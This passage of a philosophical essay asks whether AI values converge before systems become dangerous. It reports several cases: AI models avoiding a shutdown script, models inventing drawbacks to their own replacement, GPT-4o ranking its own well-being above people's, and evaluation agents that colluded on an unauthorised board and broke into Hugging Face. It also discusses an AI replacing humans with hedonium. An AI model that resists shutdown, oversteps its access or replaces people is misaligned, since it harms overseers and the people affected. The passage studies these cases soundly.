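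The variety of human values is good evidence that human-level intelligence doesn't by itself make values converge. Armstrong points out that human motivations range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and argues that if people can build a human-level AI, they can give it any goal a human has ever had. The range doesn't obviously narrow among very intelligent people. Among scientists, he cites Darwin, whom he considers very humanitarian, and Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's wartime biological experiments on prisoners. So if intelligence by itself makes values converge, it probably does so only above the level of the most intelligent humans.

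The training thesis has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on great intelligence. A chatbot that can't plan a simple event may already have absorbed conventional views about murder. Defenders of the thesis have to worry more about whether those values last as systems become more capable.

On Müller and Cannon's view, the two thresholds might coincide. They think a system needs general intelligence to take control of the world, and that general intelligence includes the ability to question one's goals. If questioning reliably led to good goals, any system able to take control would also be good. This would be an ideal answer to the timing test, because the order of the thresholds would not depend on luck. But they concede that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do "very significant damage" if people design or use it badly. They don't regard this as an existential risk, so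 their view depends on the damage such a system can do being limited.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect a danger threshold for agents that judge actions only by their outcomes. Under certain conditions, virtually any objective leads such an agent to catastrophe once it is capable enough to find extreme strategies its designers didn't foresee. With the right limit on its capability, the same agent produces valuable results. If this is correct, an agent's good behavior when it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave with the same objective when it is strong. A convergence theorist can reply that the objective won't stay the same, but she has to show that it improves before the agent is capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

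### How long the gap could last

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model completes with about a 50% success rate. This is a convenient scale for a worked example.

Suppose that the danger threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, and the convergence threshold is 2,000 hours, about a working year. (Nobody knows the real values.) If *D* is the danger threshold and *C* the convergence threshold, the number of doublings between them is

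log₂(*C*/*D*) = log₂(2,000/40) = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6.

The gap lasts about 23 months if the time horizon doubles every four months, and about 39 months if it doubles every seven.

Both rates are close to measured rates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported that the doubling time on METR's tasks was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

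| Doubling time | Period it describes | Length of a gap of 5.6 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Long-run trend (Greenblatt) | 39 months |
| 185 days | 2024 (Greenblatt) | 34 months |
| 135 days | 2025 (Greenblatt) | 25 months |
| 89 days | Since 2024 (METR) | 16.5 months |

These figures are less precise than they look. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is above the 40-hour danger threshold in the example, and the bottom is almost three doublings below it. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contain few very long tasks, and that METR has often had to guess how long those tasks would take people. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and both thresholds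 in the example are well above 16 hours.

It is also unclear whether the trend will continue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. If time horizons also grew at twice their 2025 rate, the gap would shrink from 25 months to between 12 and 13.

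The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts exaggerate what AI can do, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use it. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy.

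Slower growth in capability would delay both thresholds and lengthen the time between them. Because capability grows exponentially, disagreement about where the thresholds lie matters less than one might expect. If values converged only at 20,000 hours instead of 2,000, a gap of 23 months would grow to about 36.

Progress might also become sudden. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, quotes a description of "takeoff", the rise from below human intelligence to far above it. A slow takeoff would take years and a fast one would take months or even minutes, though the paper adds that a fast one may be impossible. If all 5.6 doublings happened in an afternoon, a late convergence might be nearly as good as an early one, unless the system did something terrible before it converged.

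### Surviving the gap

A gap between the thresholds isn't always fatal. Suppose developers build 20 dangerous systems a year, and each independently has a 1% chance of having harmful goals until values converge. The chance of at least one harmful system is then about 32% in a 23-month gap (38 systems) and about 48% in a 39-month gap (65 systems).

If people contain each harmful system with a probability of 90%, the chance that at least one escapes falls to about 4% in the shorter gap and 6% in the longer one. A convergence theorist can therefore admit that convergence comes late and still say that it limits how long containment has to work. But she can't say that the people doing the containing are unnecessary, because the remaining risk depends on them.

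A shorter gap also helps less if faster progress means developers build new systems more often. If they build three dangerous systems per doubling, they will build about 17 during the gap, whether it lasts one year or four. With a one-year gap, they will also have less time to test each system.

The gap doesn't automatically close when the first system passes the convergence threshold. There is no reason to expect a system that stays at 100 hours to become benevolent because another has reached 2,000. People can keep using the weaker system, and building ones like it will probably get cheaper. The gap is therefore a range of ability as well as a period of time. The danger ends only if people retire the systems in that range or the benevolent ones can control them.

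Values might also converge gradually. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* defines convergence as goals becoming more predictable as intelligence increases, which doesn't require a sharp threshold. Suppose that 10% of systems have harmful goals just above the danger threshold, and that this share halves with each doubling of the time horizon. If developers build the same number of systems in each of the next six doublings, about three-quarters of the harmful ones will come in the first two. Those systems would be the weakest of the dangerous ones and perhaps the easiest to stop, but people would have had the least practice at stopping them.

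The post suggests a more favourable order, in which goals converge strongly in the short term and much less in the long run. For example, if developers can easily give early systems human-compatible goals, it matters less that later systems could have almost any goal, provided the early ones can control them. Early convergence that later fades may do more to block the catastrophe argument than permanent convergence that comes late.

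### How fast moral judgment improves

Some evidence about the rate of convergence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave similar choices to 75 configurations of language models. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as whether the potential victims were young or old, people or pets, and crossing legally or illegally.

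Takemoto estimated how much each of nine factors changed the probability that a model would save someone, then compared these nine numbers with the corresponding numbers for humans overall. The distance between the two lists, *D*, is calculated like the distance between two points in space, but in nine dimensions. A model with a distance of zero would give each factor exactly the weight that people give it on average.

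Larger models were closer to the human average. If *S* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, the trend was

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10).

A model ten times as large has about 79% of the distance, because 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79. Halving the distance requires a model about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as large. Takemoto's models ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, a factor of about 3,700. Over that range, the trend predicts a fall in distance of only 56%.

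Small changes in the exponent make a large difference to how much larger a model must be to halve the distance. When Takemoto allowed for differences between model families and for whether a model used extended reasoning, the exponent became −0.12, and the model would need to be only about 320 times as large. Improvement would still be slow, because models that tripled in size every year would need more than five years to grow that much. With a doubling time of four months, their time horizons would grow more than 30,000-fold in the same period.

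The power-law trend had an R² of 0.50, so size accounted for only half of the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale. Two models of the same size could therefore differ considerably. A formula in which distance falls with the logarithm of size fit almost as well, with an R² of 0.47, so the data don't strongly favour the power law. The two formulas give different predictions for models much larger than any in the study.

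Size is also a poor measure of capability. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so Takemoto used outside estimates. And developers can make a model more capable without making it larger, by using better data or longer reasoning. Models that reasoned at length were closer to human judgments, especially if they were small. This supports the view that moral and general abilities improve together.

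However, newer models were no closer to human judgments than older ones once Takemoto controlled for size. Newer models of a given size are usually more capable, so this suggests that capability can increase without moral judgments becoming more like those of humans. Takemoto advises caution about this result because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

The larger models also differed less from one another. Takemoto thinks they may be converging on a more universal moral profile, or may just be answering more consistently. These are judgments about traffic accidents, and a model can make them without acting on them. Nobody knows what distance from the average person would be close enough, and under the power law the distance never reaches zero.

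### When goals resist change

So far the example has assumed that a system's values improve as its ability grows. But a system that judges every change by its current goals will usually try to keep those goals, so it may avoid moral reflection and never reach the shared ones.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the conditions for this argument in a discussion of the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's work. The system must care only about maximising its present utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, and be intelligent enough to predict that an action would change that function. A weak system may let its goals change because it doesn't foresee the change. There may therefore be a third threshold, at which systems begin to protect their goals. If it is at 100 hours in the example, and values would otherwise converge at 2,000, a system could get stuck with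 the values it had at 100.

A system might even refuse to become more intelligent. Suppose a paperclip maximiser learns that every system above 2,000 hours comes to love humanity. By its own standards, it should stop improving itself at 1,900 hours, where it is still very dangerous. The claim that all superintelligent systems are benevolent could then be true without making the maximiser safe, because it would avoid becoming superintelligent.

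There is some evidence that larger language models favour their existing values more. Mazeika and colleagues asked models how much they would value futures in which their preferences had reversed. For example, a model that preferred a fall in global poverty to receiving a kayak could be asked about a future in which it preferred the kayak. Larger models showed a greater tendency to dislike a reversal more when it affected a stronger preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as larger models being less willing to have their values changed.

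They add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The models only stated preferences about imaginary futures, and developers retrain such models all the time. The finding is still a difficulty for some convergence theorists, because the study also found that larger models had more similar values. If models become more similar and more attached to their values at the same time, they may settle on the values they share before reflection can improve them.

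This attachment could help the training thesis. If training gave a system good values while it was weak, its resistance to change would help preserve them as it became more capable. But the same resistance would also help preserve bad values, which is a problem for anyone who expects intelligence to correct them.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own survival by asking 23 of them to decide whether to replace one AI system with another. Each model considered the same upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. A neutral judge would give the same answer both times. Most of the models let their role override the merits in more than 40% of scenarios. As the system in use, they invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed as the successor. This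 bias towards staying in service isn't the same as wanting to keep one's goals, and the models were only judging invented cases.

The theory behind goal preservation is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, at least if rationality means only choosing suitable means to one's ends. An agent is irrational in this sense if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. Before the agent gives up a goal, it hasn't yet failed to take the means to it, and afterwards it no longer has the goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that the agent is not irrational at any time.

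A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. The critic says she is irrational if she decides not to press it, because when she decides, she still wants the wall to be blue and is rejecting something she needs for that. Southan and colleagues reply that the rule requiring people to take the necessary means to their goals has an exception when the means is keeping the goal itself. They argue that someone who gives up a goal never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time.

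The critic's objection is strong. If someone wants a blue wall, and not just to satisfy whatever wishes she will have tomorrow, she has the same reason to press the button as to buy the paint. In the discussion, Southan also limits his claim to saying that AI systems wouldn't be irrational if they abandoned their goals. He doesn't predict that they will. He accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and says there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep theirs.

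Another commenter offered one such reason by distinguishing two kinds of agent. One judges the whole future by its present values, so it tries to maximise

∑ₜ *V*₀(*s*ₜ),

where *V*₀ is its value function now and *s*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t*. Such an agent has a reason to protect its values. The other kind judges each moment by the values it will have then, so it tries to maximise ∑ₜ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ). It doesn't protect its values, but it would want to replace them at once with values that are very easy to satisfy. The commenter thinks developers are likely to build agents of the protective kind, because humans are roughly like that and present systems seem to be too.

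Neither kind of agent helps the convergence theorist much. An agent that swaps its goals for easy ones isn't moving towards the goals that other systems share, let alone goals that are good for people. If Southan and colleagues are right, convergence faces one less obstacle, but something still has to push goals in the right direction.

Systems with several goals may be less resistant to having those goals changed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. The same is true of protecting its goals from change. A system whose goals are to make paperclips and to be trusted by its developers might accept retraining.

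Developers might also be able to create that willingness deliberately. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way of modifying a goal so that the agent has no incentive to avoid updates to it, and claims that this does not reduce performance. If it works in practice, developers could correct a system's values during the gap, but they would still have to notice the mistake and choose better values themselves. The improvement would then be due to engineering rather than convergence.

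### The systems of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

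The Critical classification shows that OpenAI thinks a system can become extremely dangerous in one field while people still argue about whether it is generally intelligent. It covers only one kind of ability, so it doesn't show that Astra could disempower humanity. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, also shows uneven ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra had the highest overall score, at 166, and a record 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The worked example put both thresholds on one scale, but a system may pass the danger threshold through its skill with computers while its moral understanding is still far behind.

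During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

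The agents were capable enough to organise a large attack on outsiders, and their values did not reliably stop them. The attack was far from a catastrophe, and the agents wanted to understand a scoring system, not to harm anyone. AISI's test in the same month included an attempt to deceive a software project's maintainers, which suggests that the problem wasn't limited to one evaluation.

A convergence theorist can reply, with good reason, that none of these systems is superintelligent, so their conduct is no evidence against a thesis about superintelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the dispute over whether Astra is even an AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day look back on it as the first AGI. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar puzzles, but only 62.7%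 with the test's neutral software. The test's organisers say that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, because the puzzles are much simpler than the real world.

The reply protects the thesis, but if convergence begins only at superintelligence, the thesis gives no assurance about any system that exists now or about the next few. Its defender has to rely on something else to prevent a catastrophe before then, such as safeguards, careful testing or luck. If one of those earlier systems could cause a catastrophe, the thesis doesn't block the argument.

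She would do better to claim that the danger threshold is also still ahead. No AI has caused a catastrophe, people stopped the agents in July, and a system may need much broader abilities than Astra's to overpower humanity. If so, a convergence thesis could still pass the timing test despite the misconduct of 2026. But values would then have to improve quite a lot before systems became much more capable, and there is little sign of that yet. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, said it had very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its users wanted, and tended to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. This is one blogger's assessment, and poor judgment about users' wishes isn't the same as bad values, but it is some evidence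 against the idea that wisdom comes with intelligence by default.

It may also be hard to tell when a system reaches the danger threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) reports METR's finding that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The tests covered public models, but companies have more powerful ones they haven't released, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz. A system could therefore become dangerous before anyone outside its developer could test it.

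## Whether humans would survive under the shared values

Systems that acquire the same values in time and act on them might still leave no place for humans. The last test is therefore whether the shared values are human-friendly, meaning that humans survive under them and keep control of their future.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes "human-friendly" convergence, in which highly intelligent systems tend to treat humans well, from "benign" convergence, in which they tend to do what is morally best, whatever that turns out to be. Benign systems might not be human-friendly. The post lists the possibility that the easiest motivations to give an AI are nothing like ours and morally better than ours.

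| | Humans survive and keep control | Humans die out or lose control |
|---|---|---|
| The system's values are morally correct | Killing people is always wrong, and the system never does it. | The best possible world has no humans in it, and the system brings that world about. |
| The system's values are morally mistaken | The system protects humans by mistreating other beings that matter just as much. | The system turns everyone into paperclips. |

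The catastrophe argument is about the columns of this table, and a thesis about moral truth is about the rows. Suppose someone is certain that every system will find the moral truth and act on it, but thinks there is a 10% chance that morality requires getting rid of humans. If people build such systems and can't stop them, she should think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

### Replacing humans with happier beings

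In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers telling an AI to do whatever is morally right. The AI might work out what morality requires, which philosophers have failed to do. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes Bostrom's discussion and adds that advanced systems might do this even without instructions, as the argument from moral knowledge predicts. He thinks this is probably false but too plausible to rule out. This possibility has the same drawback as Bostrom's proposal.

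Acting morally might not be in humanity's interest. Suppose the true moral theory is a kind of hedonistic utilitarianism, on which an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that followed this theory would try to fill the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, a public question-and-answer session, suggests that the AI might first make computronium, matter arranged for computing, and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. Existing human brains are not the most efficient source of pleasure, even when simulated, so the likely result is "that we all die".

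Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive could run 1,000 digital minds, each feeling twice as much pleasure as a person does. Replacing eight billion people would then create eight trillion minds and 2,000 times as much pleasure. A strict maximiser of pleasure would replace people even for a gain of 1%, provided the killing didn't cause enough suffering to cancel the gain. It could do so without hating people, and while counting their pleasure in full, because other beings would get more pleasure from the same energy.

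This reasoning has several weak points. Digital minds might not feel anything, in which case the AI would kill everyone and create nothing of value. One person's pleasure might not make up for another person's death. Many philosophers think that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and killing people harms them, whereas nobody is harmed if the euphoric minds are never created. Kantians might also be right that it is wrong to kill people for the sake of a better total.

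If any of these objections is right, the AI is making a moral mistake, but the people still die. A defender of the convergence thesis therefore has to show both that hedonistic utilitarianism is false and that the systems would recognize this.

The catastrophe argument is about AI systems that replace humans without their consent. A defender of replacement could say that our reluctance is a prejudice in favour of our own species. We already expect to die and leave the world to our children, and we hope they will be happier than we were. It is hard to say why it should matter so much that our successors are made of flesh. This objection has some force, but children don't normally kill their parents to inherit sooner. If people freely decided, over several centuries, to leave the world to digital minds, they would have kept control of their future to the end.

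Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives a more moderate reason to look beyond human interests. He suggests that there may be norms based on the preferences of a "cosmic host", roughly the powerful beings that may already hold sway over much of the universe, and that we may have moral and prudential reasons to build AI that respects those norms. Focusing exclusively on the welfare of humans and other terrestrial beings could be "objectionable and unwise", rather as it is selfish for a person to pursue only his own interests. But a person can stop being selfish without letting his neighbours kill him, and an AI system could likewise avoid the exclusive focus Bostrom objects to and still be human-friendly.

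### The Milky Way preserve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a compromise between maximising pleasure and keeping humans alive. The AI could turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but set aside the Milky Way for us, which is about one galaxy in a hundred billion. Bostrom says he would be inclined to prefer this outcome even if it isn't morally permissible, and that this preference is consistent with giving morality great weight.

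Häggström doubts that it is. He thinks other galaxies are irrelevant to whether the choice is right, because the choice makes no difference to what happens in them. The relevant comparison is between the 10²⁴ thriving beings the preserve might hold and the 10⁴⁵ even happier ones the same galaxy could have held. On these figures, each inhabitant of the preserve takes the place of 10²¹ others. He likens calling the loss small because there is so much pleasure elsewhere to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, but he doesn't see how it is compatible with taking this kind of morality very seriously.

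If Häggström is right, we can't count on a system that maximises pleasure to spare us because keeping us would take few resources. A strict maximiser wouldn't give up 10⁴⁵ happy beings just because it has many more. It would leave us the preserve only if it valued something besides total pleasure.

Häggström also describes a case in which nobody takes our place. If sentient beings always suffer more than they enjoy, every being lowers the total of enjoyment minus suffering. The highest possible total is then zero, which requires that there be no sentient beings at all. An AI that believed this would try to exterminate all of them. Most people say they are fairly happy, but Häggström wonders whether evolution might have deluded us about this. An AI could be dangerous even if it were wrong about our happiness, and it might trust its own theory more than what people tell it.

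### Should people resist?

Dung's remark that we probably ought not to resist a morally good extinction makes sense if morality is simply a matter of bringing about the best outcome. It would be wrong for ten people to save themselves at the expense of a billion, and on this view it would be just as wrong for eight billion people to save themselves at the expense of 10⁴⁵ happier beings.

One objection is that an outcome can be good without anyone having a duty to submit to it. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and using his organs. Even if it is better for five people to live than one, the visitor is surely allowed to fight the surgeon off. A strict utilitarian will disagree, but in that case Dung's remark holds only if utilitarianism, or something close to it, is true.

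Bostrom's preference for the preserve suggests a different objection. He says it would be inconsistent with putting moral permissibility first no matter what else is at stake. But people can care a lot about morality without giving it that priority. A mother might save her own child from a fire instead of two strangers, and stand by her choice even if a philosopher convinced her it was wrong. If this attitude is reasonable, a moral duty not to resist doesn't settle whether we should resist.

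We would also need to know whether the system is right. A system with bad values could argue, perhaps very persuasively, that our extinction would be morally good. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has correct values, and a 1% chance that correct values call for our extinction. The probability that the system has correct values and calls for our extinction is then 0.9%. If a system with bad values would make the same claim half the time, the probability of a false alarm is about 5%. So if a system tells us that we ought to die, the chance that it is right is only about 15% (0.9/5.9). These figures are invented, but if extinction is rarely justified, even a fairly trustworthy system will usually be wrong when it recommends extinction.

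This means that people could almost never use Dung's remark to decide what to do. It doesn't refute the remark, which is about cases in which our extinction really is good.

### A constraint or a weight

The shared values don't have to be very friendly for humans to survive. A neighbour who doesn't care whether you flourish is still no danger to you if nothing could persuade him to break into your house. Similarly, a system might be safe if it had a firm constraint against killing or disempowering people, even if it gave no other weight to their welfare.

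The convergence theorist only needs AI systems to share one prohibition, against killing people. They could still disagree about animals, art or the distribution of wealth. Most human moral traditions contain this prohibition in some form, and Gewirth's principle would supply it. Even an AI that valued pleasure above everything else could leave us alone if it also had this constraint, and would use the matter in other galaxies to produce pleasure.

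The constraint must forbid the system from killing or disempowering people itself. A system that aimed to minimize killings might seize control of every government to prevent wars. The constraint must also cover side effects, since a system could starve people by using up farmland without attacking anyone. And it must specify how much risk is acceptable. If a system accepts a 1% chance of killing everyone each time it starts a major project, the chance that it kills everyone within 50 projects is about 40%. But forbidding any risk to human life would make it hard to run even a bus service, since road accidents can kill people.

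Several systems might also do together what none of them would do alone. Suppose 1,000 systems each buy 0.1% of the world's farmland at the market price. No single system has disempowered anyone, but together they have left people with no farmland.

If a system merely gives human welfare some weight, other goals can outweigh it, as with the system that valued a life at a million paperclips. But a small weight might go further than that example suggests. Let *x* be the share of all resources that the system leaves to humans, and *w* the weight it gives to human welfare. If the value of resources is proportional to their amount, the system maximises

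*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*).

With a weight of 1%, each unit of resources is worth 99 times as much to the system when it goes to other things, so humans get nothing. But suppose that resources have diminishing returns, so that the first units matter much more than later ones. If the system maximises

*w* ln *x* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *x*)

instead, its best choice is *x* = *w*. A system with a weight of 1% would leave humans 1% of everything.

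On a cosmic scale, even a small weight could give people a great deal. A weight of one in a hundred billion would be enough for Bostrom's preserve. But if the system controlled only the Earth, the same weight would leave people about 5,000 square metres, less than a football pitch. A small weight therefore protects people only if resources have diminishing returns for the system and it either has plenty of them or is willing to wait. Even then, people might not control their future, because the system could look after them very well while keeping them as a zoo keeps animals.

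### What the catastrophe argument has to assume

Defenders of the catastrophe argument also need assumptions about these weights, as Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. They often infer from instrumental convergence that a dangerous system would resist shutdown. But an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many of the final goals a system might have. A system that cares about human welfare has a strong reason to let people shut it down if its own actions are about to cause a catastrophe. To conclude that a dangerous system would resist anyway, defenders must assume either that it gives no final value to things like human welfare and people's preferences, or that its other goals can often outweigh the prospect of catastrophe. Thorstad considers these strong premises that need a defence.

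He is right that they don't follow from instrumental convergence. But the calculation with a 1% weight shows that the second could easily be true of a system that isn't hostile to people. The convergence theorist also needs evidence, because she must show that almost no system will give human welfare too little weight.

Thorstad suggests that a system could also be friendly enough by respecting people's requests. His dog wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but prefers to drop them when he asks. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running unless someone asks it to stop. The request would also give it information, because people who urgently want to switch it off may have noticed a danger it has missed. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that agents that always do what we want would be hard to build. Thorstad replies that his dog does not always do what he wants but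 will not eat him, so a system can be friendly enough without always obeying.

The comparison is reassuring partly because people have bred dogs to live with them for thousands of years, and because most dogs aren't capable of eating their owners. A tame tiger also does most of what its owner wants, but it can kill its owner. Still, Thorstad is right that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning that everyone will die.

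The paper discusses an experiment that bears on how firm this respect currently is. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's figure fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

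Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence about catastrophes, since only maths problems were at stake and most of the models followed instructions. That seems fair, but a constraint isn't yet firm if it depends on how carefully someone words the request.

It is also unclear whether a constraint learned in ordinary situations would hold in an unprecedented one. Some formal arguments for pessimism assume that training places no limits on what a system does in situations it hasn't met. Thorstad objects that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. This is a good objection to the formal arguments, but an opportunity to take control of the world differs from anything in a model's training far more than an albino snake differs from a garden snake.

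### What language models converge on

Mazeika and colleagues have the most direct evidence about which values AI systems come to share. The choices described earlier came from 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and covered 500 outcomes. To turn the choices into numbers, the researchers treated the value of each outcome to a model as a random quantity with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then

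*P*(*x* ≻ *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the difference between the means compared with the noise, the more reliably the model chooses *x*.

Each model had a list of values for the same outcomes, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were. The better two models did on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the more alike their values tended to be. Larger models were also more consistent. They almost never preferred A to B and B to C but also C to A, and in open-ended questions the largest models chose their highest-valued option over 60% of the time.

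Some of the values were unattractive. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value of *N* units of a good *X*, such as lives in a given country, closely followed the curve

*U_X*(*N*) = *a_X* ln *N* + *b_X*,

where *a_X* and *b_X* are constants for that good. They could then work out how many units of one good a model valued as highly as a given number of units of another. GPT-4o was willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued American lives well below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and the well-being of other AI systems above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if someone asks about them directly.

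A system that values people unequally wouldn't necessarily wipe any of them out. GPT-4o's preference for its own well-being is more worrying, because it resembles the replacement case. Developers can run millions of copies of a model, so if a powerful system gave each copy's well-being more weight than a person's, the copies' combined well-being could soon outweigh humanity's.

The findings about power are more encouraging. Mazeika and colleagues scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which requires physical force, from other kinds. Larger models were strongly averse to coercive power. If this aversion is real and lasts, it is close to the firm constraint that the convergence theorist needs. But some capable models still valued coercive power highly. Models of all sizes moderately liked non-coercive power, and people could lose control of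 their future without violence if AI systems gradually took over companies and public offices. The models also tended to favour outcomes in which AI systems similar to themselves multiplied.

### Do these numbers measure values?

Mazeika and colleagues made the models choose A or B. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated part of the study with a third option, indifference, and the main findings did not replicate. With that option, GPT-4o valued lives equally across nationalities. A man who likes tea and coffee equally may say "tea" every time a waiter makes him choose, and the formula above will then show a clear preference.

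This explains how a model could seem to prefer ten lives in Nigeria to ten in the United States. It less clearly explains why a model would give up ten lives for one, unless the numbers had little effect on its choice. And a model that chooses indifference may just have learned that this is the polite answer. Khan and colleagues do show that a small change in method can remove an alarming result.

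They found similar instability in other tests. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and changed only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Surveys this sensitive to format aren't a reliable way to tell whether a model's values are friendly to humans.

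Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, on preferences about policies and about saving the lives of people of different religions and nationalities, or of different animals. The preferences were again coherent, in that rankings based on some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

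Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether the models would work harder for what they preferred. They set each model a task, such as writing an essay or translating from Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was the best. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. There was no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. But when the prompt simply urged a model to do well, the judges preferred its work 76.8% of the time.

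So a model that ranks some nationalities above others may have no hidden plan to help the ones it favors. But this gives the convergence theorist little support, because a model's friendly preferences might have just as little effect on what it does. The experiment also tests only one way of acting on a preference. A translator who prefers cats to dogs may work equally hard for a cat charity and a dog charity, and still leave all her money to the cat charity. The models produced worse work when success would fund something generally harmful, and the judges preferred the harmful version only 40.5% of the time. That looks a little like a constraint, but a weak one, since the models still did the work.

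Even a consistent ranking doesn't show how much weight a model gives to each thing. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $15 for a lamp and $10 for a mug, she should be willing to pay $5 to swap the mug for the lamp. The models' answers were too inconsistent in this respect for any single set of values to summarise them faithfully. The judgments were about what other people want, so they aren't direct evidence about the models' own values. But they are a reason for caution about exact exchange rates, and about any claim that a model gives human welfare enough weight to keep people safe.

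### Distance from people

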